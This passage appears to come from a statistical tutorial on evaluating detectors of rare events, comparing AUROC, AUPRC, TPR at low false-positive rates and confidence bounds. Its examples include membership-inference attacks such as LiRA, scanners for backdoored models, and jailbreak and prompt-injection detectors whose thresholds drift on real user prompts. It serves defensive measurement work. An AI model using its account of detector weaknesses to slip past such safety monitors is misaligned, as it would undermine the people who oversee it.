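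The reason is the same as for detector F. The model has a very low loss on some easy pictures whether or not it trained on them, so many non-members rank near the top. But a very high loss is very strong evidence that the model never saw the picture, and the attack correctly identified all of the 1% with the highest loss as non-members. Its balanced accuracy came largely from recognising non-members.

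Carlini and colleagues then built an attack called LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, that allows for how easy each picture is. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, half with the picture in question and half without it, and fits a bell curve to the models' confidence in each group. The score is how much better the target model's confidence fits the "with" curve than the "without" curve. On CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, the comparison came out like this:

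| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues: low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues: unusual pictures only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Long and colleagues' attack makes confident guesses only about a minority of unusual pictures, so its accuracy is very low, yet at a low FPR it finds members that the low-loss attack can't. Several ways of computing LiRA's score all gave AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.72, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

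"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends publishing the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, if a single number is needed, adding the TPR at a fixed FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. It recommends this over precision because the TPR and FPR don't depend on the share of members in the population, which is often unknown.

Five years later, many papers follow this advice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes a recent consensus on using the TPR at an extremely low FPR. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares attacks by their TPR at 0.1% FPR. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats TPR at low FPR and partial AUROC as primary metrics and AUROC as supplementary. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, recommends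 reporting the TPR at 0.1% and 1% FPR alongside AUROC if the test set is large enough. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its decisions, gives similar advice.

Reporting at low false-positive rates is still uneven. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports no results below 1% FPR. *AutoMIA* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure and reports the TPR at 5% FPR in an appendix. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) lists five measures for its attacks, including AUROC and accuracy but not the TPR at a fixed low FPR. These papers are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the field has changed its reporting.

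The newer results do confirm that the choice of measure matters. In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) tested eight attacks in a setting where the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know how its owner trained it. On CIFAR-10, their own attack and a simple gradient-based one both had an AUROC of 0.81, but at an FPR of 0.01%, theirs caught 2.76% of members and the simple one caught 0.11%. The bell-curve model predicts a TPR of about 0.7% for that AUROC, which is between the two results. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, precision would be about 22% for their attack and 1% for the simple one. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, two attacks with an AUROC of 0.95 caught 14.86% and 0.52% of members at the same FPR.

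AUROC can even rank attacks in the opposite order from their TPRs at a low FPR. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, compared a cheaper version of LiRA with an attack that applies one threshold to every picture. The single-threshold attack had the higher AUROC, 0.600 against 0.556. But at an FPR of 0.1% it caught only 0.097% of members, which is no better than guessing, while the cheaper LiRA caught 3.3%. Some detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) also have a high AUROC but a low TPR at the FPRs that matter.

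The gap between the TPR predicted from AUROC and the measured TPR is not always large. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.878 for its best-studied attack, with a TPR of 15–40% at 1% FPR and 4–18% at 0.1% FPR, depending on the kind of text. The bell-curve model predicts about 25% and 7%, which are within those ranges.

Fixing the FPR at a low value still doesn't determine what fraction of flags are true. Jebreel and colleagues made this criticism of the new consensus and recomputed the precision of published attacks, assuming that 10% of candidates are members. One attack on CIFAR-100 had a TPR of 7.3% at 0.1% FPR. Its precision was 98.65% on a balanced test set and 89% at their base rate, and it would be about 7% if one candidate in 1,000 were a member. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and data set met their requirement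 of at least 95% precision, although some of the others couldn't be checked because the papers had published too little information.

The usual calculation also sets the threshold using the true labels of the test cases, which an attacker doesn't have. When Jebreel and Sánchez used shadow models instead to set LiRA's threshold for a target FPR of 0.001%, the average FPR on CIFAR-10 models trained to avoid overfitting was 0.033%.

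### When AUROC is still useful

AUROC is still a good measure of how well a scoring rule ranks positive cases above clean ones. McDermott and colleagues show that swapping any two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount, wherever they are in the ranking. They argue that this equal weighting is right when nobody has yet decided how a detector will be used, because there is then no reason to care more about one mistake than another. If the detector must raise few false alarms, mistakes near the top of the ranking matter more, and AUROC is the wrong measure.

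AUROC is also easier to compare across test sets with different base rates than AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It makes good use of small test sets because it draws on every pair of one positive and one clean example. A researcher with 50 backdoored models and 50 clean ones can get a rough AUROC, but can't measure TPR at 0.1% FPR.

Comparing two detectors by AUROC is safest when one's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, because the detector with the higher AUROC is then better at every FPR. In the equal-width bell-curve model, this is always the case because a larger d raises the whole curve. When the curves cross, which detector is better depends on the FPR. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives an example in which the scoring rule with the higher AUROC has the lower partial AUROC for FPRs between 10% and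 20%. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) found a real case on CIFAR-10, where an established attack called RMIA had the higher AUROC but an attack based on quantile regression did better at low FPRs, as it did on every data set tested.

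## Precision–recall curves, and the dispute over which summary suits rare events

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) at every threshold. It uses precision where the ROC curve uses the FPR, so it changes with the base rate.

In the earlier example, two hijacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.7, and four clean ones score 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.9, the detector flags one hijacked session, so recall is 50% and precision is 100%. At 0.8 it also flags a clean session, and precision drops to 50%. At 0.7 it catches the other hijacked session, so recall reaches 100% and precision rises to 67%. Lower thresholds only add clean sessions, and precision falls to 33% when all six are flagged.

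The area under this curve, AUPRC, is usually computed as average precision. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) gives the standard formula, which sums the precision at each threshold multiplied by the recall gained there. Recall rises only when the detector catches another positive case, so this is the same as averaging the precision at the score of each positive case. In this example, average precision is (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. If the test set held a thousand copies of each clean session, precision at the second hijacked session would be 2 in 1,002 and average precision would fall to 0.50, while AUROC would still be 0.875.

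A detector that scores at random flags a random sample of the cases, so on average a share π of its flags are true at any threshold. Its curve is a flat line at π, the base rate, and its AUPRC is also π. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore worse than chance on a balanced test set, but 300 times the chance level at a base rate of one in 1,000. For this reason, *Routine laboratory trajectories* divides average precision by the base rate and calls the result the enrichment ratio. A high base rate can also make a useless detector look good. Hermary and colleagues point to a common image benchmark in which 90% of the test cases are anomalies, so random scores get an AUPRC of 0.90. A perfect ranking, however, scores 1.0 at any base rate, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, points out.

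On a precision–recall plot, a straight line between two measured points generally doesn't show performance the detector can achieve, as *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) explains, following a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich. Straight lines do work on a ROC plot, because choosing at random between the two thresholds can achieve any point on the line. Detector M from the previous section shows how large the error can be. At a base rate of one in 1,000, its precision is 100% at 98% recall and 0.1% at 100% recall. A straight line would put its precision at 99% recall at about 50%, but the true figure is 0.2%, because the detector has to flag half of all clean cases to reach that recall.

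### The case for AUPRC

Davis and Goadrich also proved that if one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere, its precision–recall curve does too, and vice versa. This is because, at the same recall and base rate, higher precision means a lower FPR. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that AUPRC then favours the detector that does better at low FPRs.

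That is the range a rare-event detector has to work in, and it is the best argument for AUPRC. The three detectors from the previous section all have an AUROC of 0.99. Their AUPRCs are:

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC, half the cases positive | AUPRC, one case in 1,000 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: misses 2% of positives | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Bell curves | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| F: confuses 2% of clean cases with positives | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

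The AUPRC in the last column shows that F is nearly useless, but the AUPRC in the middle column shows almost nothing. Researchers who test on a balanced set gain very little by reporting AUPRC instead of AUROC, and writers who recommend AUPRC for rare events don't always mention this.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made what is probably the best-known case for the precision–recall view. They compare a classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% on two sets of 20 cases. With ten positives, its precision is 60%. With five, its precision falls to 33%, although its accuracy is still 60% and its TPR and FPR are unchanged. They object that readers of ROC plots give specificity "an intuitive but wrong interpretation". The plot is correct, but readers draw the wrong conclusion from it about how many flags will be true.

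*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a large consensus guide to measures for medical image analysis, recommends AUROC for comparing performance across data sets. When the rare class is the one that matters, it describes average precision as potentially crucial and warns that people may read AUROC too optimistically. In the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has an average precision of only about 0.3 when one case in 200 is positive.

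### McDermott and colleagues' objection

McDermott and colleagues set out to refute the general claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positive cases are rare. They start by putting AUPRC into the same form as their formula for AUROC from the previous section. With E for the average over thresholds set at the score of each positive case:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR / share flagged]

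The share flagged is the fraction of all cases, positive and clean, that score above the threshold. In the second formula, (1 − π) × FPR is the fraction of all cases that are clean but flagged. Dividing it by the share flagged gives the fraction of flags that are false, which is one minus precision. In the six-session example, the threshold at 0.9 has no false flags, so its term is 0. The threshold at 0.7 has an FPR of 25% and flags half the sessions, so its term is 0.67 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.33. The two terms average 0.17, so AUPRC is 0.83, as before.

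Apart from the constant 1 − π, the measures differ only in that AUPRC divides the FPR by the share of cases flagged. A given FPR therefore lowers AUPRC ten times as much at a threshold that flags 0.1% of cases as at one that flags 1%. Correcting a mistake (swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order) raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but McDermott and colleagues prove that it raises AUPRC more when the mistake is nearer the top.

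Moving a positive up one place can raise average precision much more near the top of the ranking than lower down. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases and two positives, ranked 2nd and 102nd. Moving the upper one to first place raises precision at its score from 50% to 100% and average precision by 0.25. Moving the lower one to 101st place raises average precision by 0.0001. Each move puts one more of the 1,996 positive–clean pairs in the right order, so AUROC rises by 0.0005 both times.

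From this they conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on how people will use the detector, not on class imbalance. The base rate still matters for rare events because it restricts those uses. A team that wants half its flags to be true has to set a very high threshold, so it has good reason to care about mistakes among the highest-scoring cases.

McDermott and colleagues also consider two groups with different base rates. Suppose the detector's scores are calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, so that 20% of its cases with a score of 0.2 are positive. If positives in that group are rare enough, almost none of its cases get high scores, and the mistakes near the top of the ranking all come from the other group. They prove that as the lower base rate approaches zero, the single correction that raises AUPRC most involves only cases from the group with the higher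 base rate. A developer who picks models by AUPRC may therefore improve the detector for that group and neglect the other. In a scan of models from two repositories, the neglected group would be the repository where backdoors are rarer.

They tested this first on simulated scores for two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, starting from an overall AUROC of 0.85. In one experiment, at each of 50 steps, they corrected the mistake whose correction most raised the chosen measure. In the other, they shuffled the ranking slightly, kept the best of 15 shuffles, and repeated this 25 times. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate, and in the shuffling experiment the other group's AUROC fell. These simulations are small, since 100 cases at a base rate of 1% include about one positive, but the pattern held on average over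 20 random data sets.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public data sets, including one on criminal reoffending and one on hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and race. Where the groups had similar base rates, the results were mixed. AUPRC's tendency to favour the group with more positives grew with the gap in base rates (rank correlation 0.905), but McDermott and colleagues describe the effect as mild. The theorem also assumes perfect calibration in one group, which real detectors rarely have.

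Finally, to find where the general claim came from, they searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly automating the search with a language model, and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim, so about seven in ten cited no source that made it. The most common citation, in 144 papers, was Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision–recall curve can be more informative under imbalance, but not that the area under it is better for choosing between models.

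*VAE-Inf* (2026) still credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with demonstrating that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC on highly imbalanced data, though their title and main argument are about the plots rather than the areas under them. Its warning that abundant normal cases may dominate AUROC can't be right as stated, because adding more normal cases of the same kind doesn't change AUROC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives a sounder reason for caution, which is that a low FPR can still mean many false positives.

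### Retrieval, screening and model comparison

The case for AUPRC is strongest in retrieval, where someone works down a ranked list from the top and each false lead wastes time or money. McDermott and colleagues concede this, giving the example of choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. An analyst with time to check only 20 flagged agent sessions a day is in a similar position.

AUPRC averages over every level of recall, including levels the analyst will never reach. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for users who must limit the share of false flags, and proposes measuring the highest recall possible within that limit. If one case in 1,000 is positive and at least half the flags must be true, detector M has a recall of 98% and the bell-curve detector about 50%. Detector F has a recall of zero because no threshold gives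 it enough precision. A team with such a limit can act on these figures more easily than on AUPRCs of 0.98, 0.51 and 0.05.

In screening, missing a case is the worse error, so the threshold must be low enough to catch nearly all positives. The workload then depends on how many clean cases score above the lowest-scoring positives. AUPRC gives those positives very little weight, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC instead. AUROC gives them more weight but doesn't focus on them either.

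*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which 11 teams built software to find early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The organisers ranked the teams by precision at 90% recall. They calculated it on the full test set, where 12% of images were positive, and on 1,000 resampled versions with 100 negative images for every positive one. The winning team had an AUROC of 0.920, but its precision at 90% recall was 32% on the full set and 3.5% at the realistic ratio. The 32% figure implies an FPR of about 27%, which would be hard to guess from the AUROC alone.

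McDermott and colleagues' argument for AUROC holds up for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used. But developers of backdoor scanners and hijack detectors usually know that positives will be rare and that somebody must check the flags. They could reasonably give more weight to low FPRs if they have enough data. *Resolving power* examines whether AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the ranking is worth its loss of statistical precision. With 50 backdoored models in a test set, it may well not be.

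According to *Spatial Aggregation*, ROC curves can be ranked objectively only when one lies above the other throughout. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) warns that if a detector is better over only part of the range, its advantage on the ROC plot may not carry over to the precision–recall plot, or vice versa.

### The same detector at different class ratios

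Two other common summaries, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), describe a detector at a single threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is close to the smaller of the two when they are far apart:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MCC is the correlation between the detector's decisions and the truth. It is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 on average for random ones. If q is the share of cases flagged, it can be written as:

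MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √( π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)) )

The first factor, which Peirce proposed as a measure for Finley's tornado forecasts, doesn't depend on the base rate, but the square root does.

The detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% shows how much all these figures change. To calculate its AUROC and AUPRC as well, we can assume that its scores follow the bell-curve model, with the curves just far enough apart to produce those two rates at one threshold.

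| Measure | 50% positive | 1% positive | 0.1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| AUPRC | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| MCC | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The detector is the same in every column. AUPRC falls more slowly than F1 because it includes higher thresholds, where precision is still good. A user at the lower base rates could get a better F1 by raising the threshold, so the threshold that maximises F1 on a balanced test set is usually wrong for rare events.

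MCC has a reputation for coping well with imbalance, but its value for a detector that works still changes with the class ratio, as the last row shows. Hermary and colleagues found that its average for random predictions is the same at every class ratio, whereas the averages for F1 and AUPRC change. Dependence on the class ratio is sometimes useful. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe a screening system with sensitivity and specificity both close to 1 and only about half its flags correct. Of the measures they compare, only F1 and MCC have values that are good but not perfect.

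F1 also depends on how the researcher picks the threshold. *VAE-Inf* flags as many cases as there are positives in the data, for example the top 0.17% in a set of credit card transactions. The number of false positives then equals the number of missed positives, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but it requires knowing the base rate, which users in the field often don't know.

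Changing the class ratio can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this for both F1 and AUPRC, and warns that researchers could pick the ratio at which their own method wins. Suppose one detector, like M, catches 60% of positives with no false alarms and scores the other 40% like clean cases. Its AUPRC is 0.86 on a balanced test set and 0.61 at a base rate of 1%. Another, like F, scores 10% of clean cases like positives. Its AUPRC is higher on the balanced set, at 0.91, but falls to 0.09 at 1%.

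The leading team also changed with the base rate in the oesophagus competition. IMSY, the overall winner, had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, at 0.822. At 100 negatives to one positive, UT had the highest median AUPRC, at 0.532, and came first in 58% of the resampled sets. MEDAI came first in 40%, leaving about 2% for all other teams, including IMSY. Presumably IMSY's software had a few more false alarms among its highest scores, where they matter most when positives are rare.

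Brabec and colleagues recommend that papers state the class ratio with every AUPRC, and preferably plot AUPRC against the base rate. For a single threshold, they suggest plotting precision against the base rate on a logarithmic axis, so that readers can look up the precision at their own base rate.

### Precision at a chosen base rate

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a correction that produces a comparable number from any test set. They work for a payments company, where the share of fraudulent transactions changes from day to day. When the AUPRC of a fraud detector fell, they couldn't tell whether the detector had got worse or fraud had simply become rarer. Their solution is to choose a reference base rate, π₀, and count each false flag with a weight w:

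corrected precision = true flags / (true flags + w × false flags)

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the base rate in the test set. Suppose a balanced set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 clean cases, and the detector flags 900 of the positive cases and 10 of the clean ones. For a reference rate of 1%, w is 99, so the corrected precision is 900 / (900 + 99 × 10), or 48%. This matches the table above because the correction is the ordinary precision formula with π₀ as the base rate. Applying it at every threshold gives a corrected precision–recall curve and average precision. F1 can be corrected in the same way.

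Siblini and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with base rates from 50% down to 0.1%. The ordinary AUPRC and F1 fell steeply, while the corrected versions barely changed. When they made the task harder, the corrected measures fell smoothly, as a measure of quality should. On real credit card data with 0.17% fraud, the formula gave nearly the same AUPRC as randomly discarding cases to reach the desired ratio and averaging over 1,000 repetitions. The formula needs only one pass and discards no data.

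The choice of the reference rate π₀ matters a great deal. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of about 600 data sets, using several measures. On the four data sets with fewer than 1% positives, rankings by AUPRC corrected to a reference rate of 50% agreed better with rankings by AUROC than with rankings by the original AUPRC. Correcting to 50% removes most of the extra weight that AUPRC gives to false positives, and that weight was the reason for using AUPRC. Siblini and colleagues advise choosing a realistic rate, such as the historical average for monitoring a system over time, or the lowest rate expected in use for a worst-case estimate before deployment.

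The correction changes only the class ratio, so if the clean cases in use are harder than those in the test set, the FPR will be higher and the corrected precision too optimistic. The correction also magnifies chance variation in the number of false flags. In the balanced example, each false flag counts 99 times, so five false flags instead of ten would have raised the corrected precision from 48% to 65%. With no false flags, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any reference rate.

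## Measuring a small false-positive rate, and why it changes in use

A measured FPR of zero means little until we know how many clean cases were tested. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5% would produce no false alarms on 100 clean cases about 61% of the time. If the same detector had a TPR of 90% and the base rate were one in 1,000, about 85% of its flags would be false.

### No false alarms in n clean cases

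Suppose the true FPR is f and the detector's errors on different clean cases are independent. Each clean case then has a probability 1 − f of passing, and all n pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The higher f is, the less likely this becomes. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true FPR were higher than this bound, a test would produce no false alarms less than 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same bound for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn doctors not to conclude from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

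The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation to surgeons who report no complications, when n is above 30. The table gives the exact bound and the precision of a detector with an FPR at that bound and a TPR of 90%, at a base rate of one in 1,000.

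| Clean cases, with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on FPR | Precision at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 90% |

To support a claim that the FPR is at most 0.1%, a researcher needs to test 2,995 clean cases with no false alarms. A detector can meet the claim and still fail this test. With a true FPR of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 2,995 clean cases. Even with a true FPR of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. One false alarm raises the number of clean cases needed to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. So 3,000 clean cases is a minimum, and it is likely to be enough only if the detector's true FPR is far below 0.1%.

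### Intervals for other counts, and for precision

If the detector does raise some false alarms, the standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the FPR at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the FPR at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the form that software uses. For x false alarms in n clean cases:

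lower limit = Beta⁻¹(0.025; x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = Beta⁻¹(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the value below which a fraction q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. Most statistics packages include this function.

Precision falls as the FPR rises, so we can put each limit into the precision formula to get an interval for precision. Here are four test sets with the same measured FPR of 0.1%, and the precision each implies at a base rate of one in 1,000 if the TPR is known to be 90%:

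| False alarms / clean cases | 95% interval for FPR | Estimated precision | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1,000 | 0.0025% to 0.56% | 47% | 14% to 97% |
| 3 / 3,000 | 0.021% to 0.29% | 47% | 24% to 81% |
| 10 / 10,000 | 0.048% to 0.18% | 47% | 33% to 65% |
| 100 / 100,000 | 0.081% to 0.12% | 47% | 43% to 53% |

The width of the confidence interval for the false-positive rate, relative to the estimate, depends mainly on the number of false alarms rather than the number of clean cases. If a test produces only one false alarm, we can't tell whether the detector is excellent or close to useless at this base rate.

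These intervals are two-sided and leave 2.5% at each end, whereas the bound in the previous table is one-sided and leaves 5% at one end. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the two-sided limit after no events, which works out at about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for the one-sided bound. A paper should therefore state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

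Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, whatever that rate is. Thulin finds that in large samples they are wider on average than good approximate intervals by about 1/n, the amount one false alarm adds to the measured rate. Approximations are reasonable when there are dozens of false alarms. But when there are none, the formula taught in most introductory courses, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of zero width. So does the bootstrap, which resamples the test set many times, because resampling a set with no false alarms never produces one.

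The TPR is uncertain too, but this usually matters less, because a TPR measured at 90% can't be wrong by a factor of ten, as the FPR easily can. If a detector catches 45 of 50 positive cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its TPR is 80%. Using 80% instead of 90% lowers the precision in the 3,000-case row of the first table from 47% to 45%.

Using the worst plausible value for both rates at once gives a bound that is more cautious than its 95% label implies. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of combining several bounds from the 3/n rule. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, go further, arguing that 95% bounds may be counterproductive when people use them in later predictions or decisions. They recommend a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test result with a prior distribution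 describing what people already knew about the rate.

That works well when there is real prior knowledge, but without it the choice of prior can matter as much as the data. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean cases. A uniform prior, which treats every FPR from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives an expected FPR of 0.10%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.05%. In the example above, these imply precisions of 47% and 64%. Winkler and colleagues themselves warn that such default priors can lead to conflicting advice. The exact bound seems better to publish, since readers with different prior beliefs can all use it. Abbasi and colleagues did this for a detector with no false alarms, reporting its precision at a 2% attack rate as at least 0.771 instead of 1.

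### Cases that are related to each other

The bounds assume independent errors, but errors on a test set are often correlated. A researcher may produce hundreds of clean models by fine-tuning a few base models, or thousands of clean prompts by filling in a few templates. If the detector wrongly flags one of them, it will probably also flag others from the same base model or template.

A standard correction replaces n with an effective sample size. If the cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two cases from the same group, then:

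effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Take 3,000 clean prompts from 30 templates, with 100 prompts each and no false alarms. If ρ is zero, the upper bound on the FPR is 0.10%. If ρ is 0.01, the effective n is about 1,500 and the bound doubles to 0.20%. If ρ is 0.1, the effective n is 275 and the bound is 1.1%. At the extreme, when the detector always treats all prompts from a template alike, ρ is 1, only the 30 templates count, and the bound is 9.5%. (The correction is approximate for very rare errors, but it shows the size of the problem.)

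Researchers can't estimate ρ from a test with no false alarms, because there are no errors to correlate. Instead, they have to judge how similar the cases are by looking at how they were made. Writing more templates helps far more than writing more prompts per template. Similarly, adding base models helps far more than adding models built on the same ones. If 1,000 clean models are built on only five base models, a scanner that handles those five well could still flag nearly every model built on a sixth.

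With enough groups, researchers can get a valid confidence interval by resampling whole groups. Abbasi and colleagues resampled their recorded agent runs by 117 groups of related tasks instead of by individual run.

### Reweighting a test set or discarding positives

One common way to estimate precision at a low base rate from a balanced test set is to keep every case and put the desired base rate into the formula, as Siblini and colleagues do. The other is to discard positive cases at random until the remaining set has the desired base rate.

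Suppose a test set has 800 hijacked sessions and 800 clean ones, and we want the precision at a base rate of 2%. If we discard hijacked sessions to reach that rate, 16 are left. If the true TPR is 80%, the standard deviation of the measured TPR is 10 percentage points with 16 hijacked sessions and 1.4 points with all 800. The FPR estimate doesn't improve, because it uses the same 800 clean sessions. At a base rate of one in 1,000, less than one hijacked session would be left.

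Reweighting is therefore the better choice. An earlier version of Abbasi and colleagues' study discarded positives, and at 2% one detector's interval was 2.46 times wider than with reweighting. Discarding is useful for estimating how much results would vary between real test sets with few positives, as in the repeated samples from the oesophagus competition.

Neither method adds information about clean cases, which is usually what is missing. Copying each clean case many times to lower the base rate doesn't add any either, because the copies are perfectly correlated and so leave the effective sample size unchanged.

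### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Researchers who report a TPR "at 1% FPR" usually choose the threshold on the same cases they test on, so the measured FPR equals the target by construction. If k of n clean cases score above that threshold, the true FPR is on average (k + 1)/(n + 1), slightly higher than the measured k/n.

When the same clean cases are used to set the threshold and measure the FPR, the measured FPR is too low on average. The difference is negligible for 50 false alarms in 5,000 clean cases, but it matters for very low FPRs. If a researcher with 500 clean cases sets the threshold at the highest clean score and reports no false alarms, the true FPR averages 0.2%. At a base rate of one in 1,000 and a TPR of 90%, that gives a precision of about 31%, whereas the measured FPR of zero implies 100%. The estimate of zero is therefore misleading, although the upper bound of 0.60%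 still holds for a single detector with its threshold set this way.

Choosing between detectors on the test data also invalidates the bound. Suppose a researcher tries 20 detectors with fixed thresholds on 500 clean cases, and each has a true FPR of 0.6%. Each has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. If their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one raises none, and the researcher may then publish that detector with a bound it doesn't meet.

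The remedy is to set the threshold on one collection of clean cases, called the calibration set, and measure the FPR on another. This removes the optimistic bias, but the measured FPR applies only to clean cases like those in the second collection.

### When the clean cases change

An FPR is an average over different kinds of clean case:

FPR = sum over kinds of (share of that kind × FPR on that kind)

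So the FPR changes with the mix of negatives, even if the detector and its threshold stay the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports an example from the detection of prompt injection, the planting of an attacker's instructions in text that a model reads. With fixed thresholds, three detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. Suppose such prompts make up 1% of harmless traffic, and the detector that flagged 46% of them flags 0.1% of the rest. Its overall FPR would be 0.56%, and more than four-fifths of its false alarms would come from that 1%. Even a very large test set would give an FPR of about 0.1% if it left those prompts out.

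Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens to a threshold when the clean prompts change. They studied four detectors of jailbreaks that read signals from inside a language model:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of reference prompts already labelled benign or malicious, and flags unusual patterns.
- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (the changes to the model's parameters that it would call for in training) with those of safe and unsafe examples.
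- HiddenDetect searches the model's hidden states for signs of refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

As a baseline, they added windowed perplexity, which measures only how unnatural stretches of the text look. They ran everything on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of jailbreaks, including odd-looking suffixes, translation into Zulu and persuasive rewriting.

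Each threshold was set so that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, scored above it. When the thresholds were applied to 500 prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users, MTK's false-positive rate was 11.6% on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the target.

Some of that could be chance, since a calibration set of 200 is small. A threshold that 10 of 200 prompts exceed has a true FPR of 5.5% on average, by the (k + 1)/(n + 1) formula, and the true FPR exceeds 8% about one time in 20. Tehabsim and colleagues allowed for chance variation in both sets and put the limit of what it could explain at about 9%. Most of the 20 detector-model combinations were above that limit, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. On WildChat, a second set of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5%.

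They also checked other explanations. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower FPRs than calibrating on Dolly, so sample size wasn't the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason is that Dolly also supplied some of the benign reference data. These detectors therefore score other Dolly prompts as especially normal, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

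### What recalibration cost

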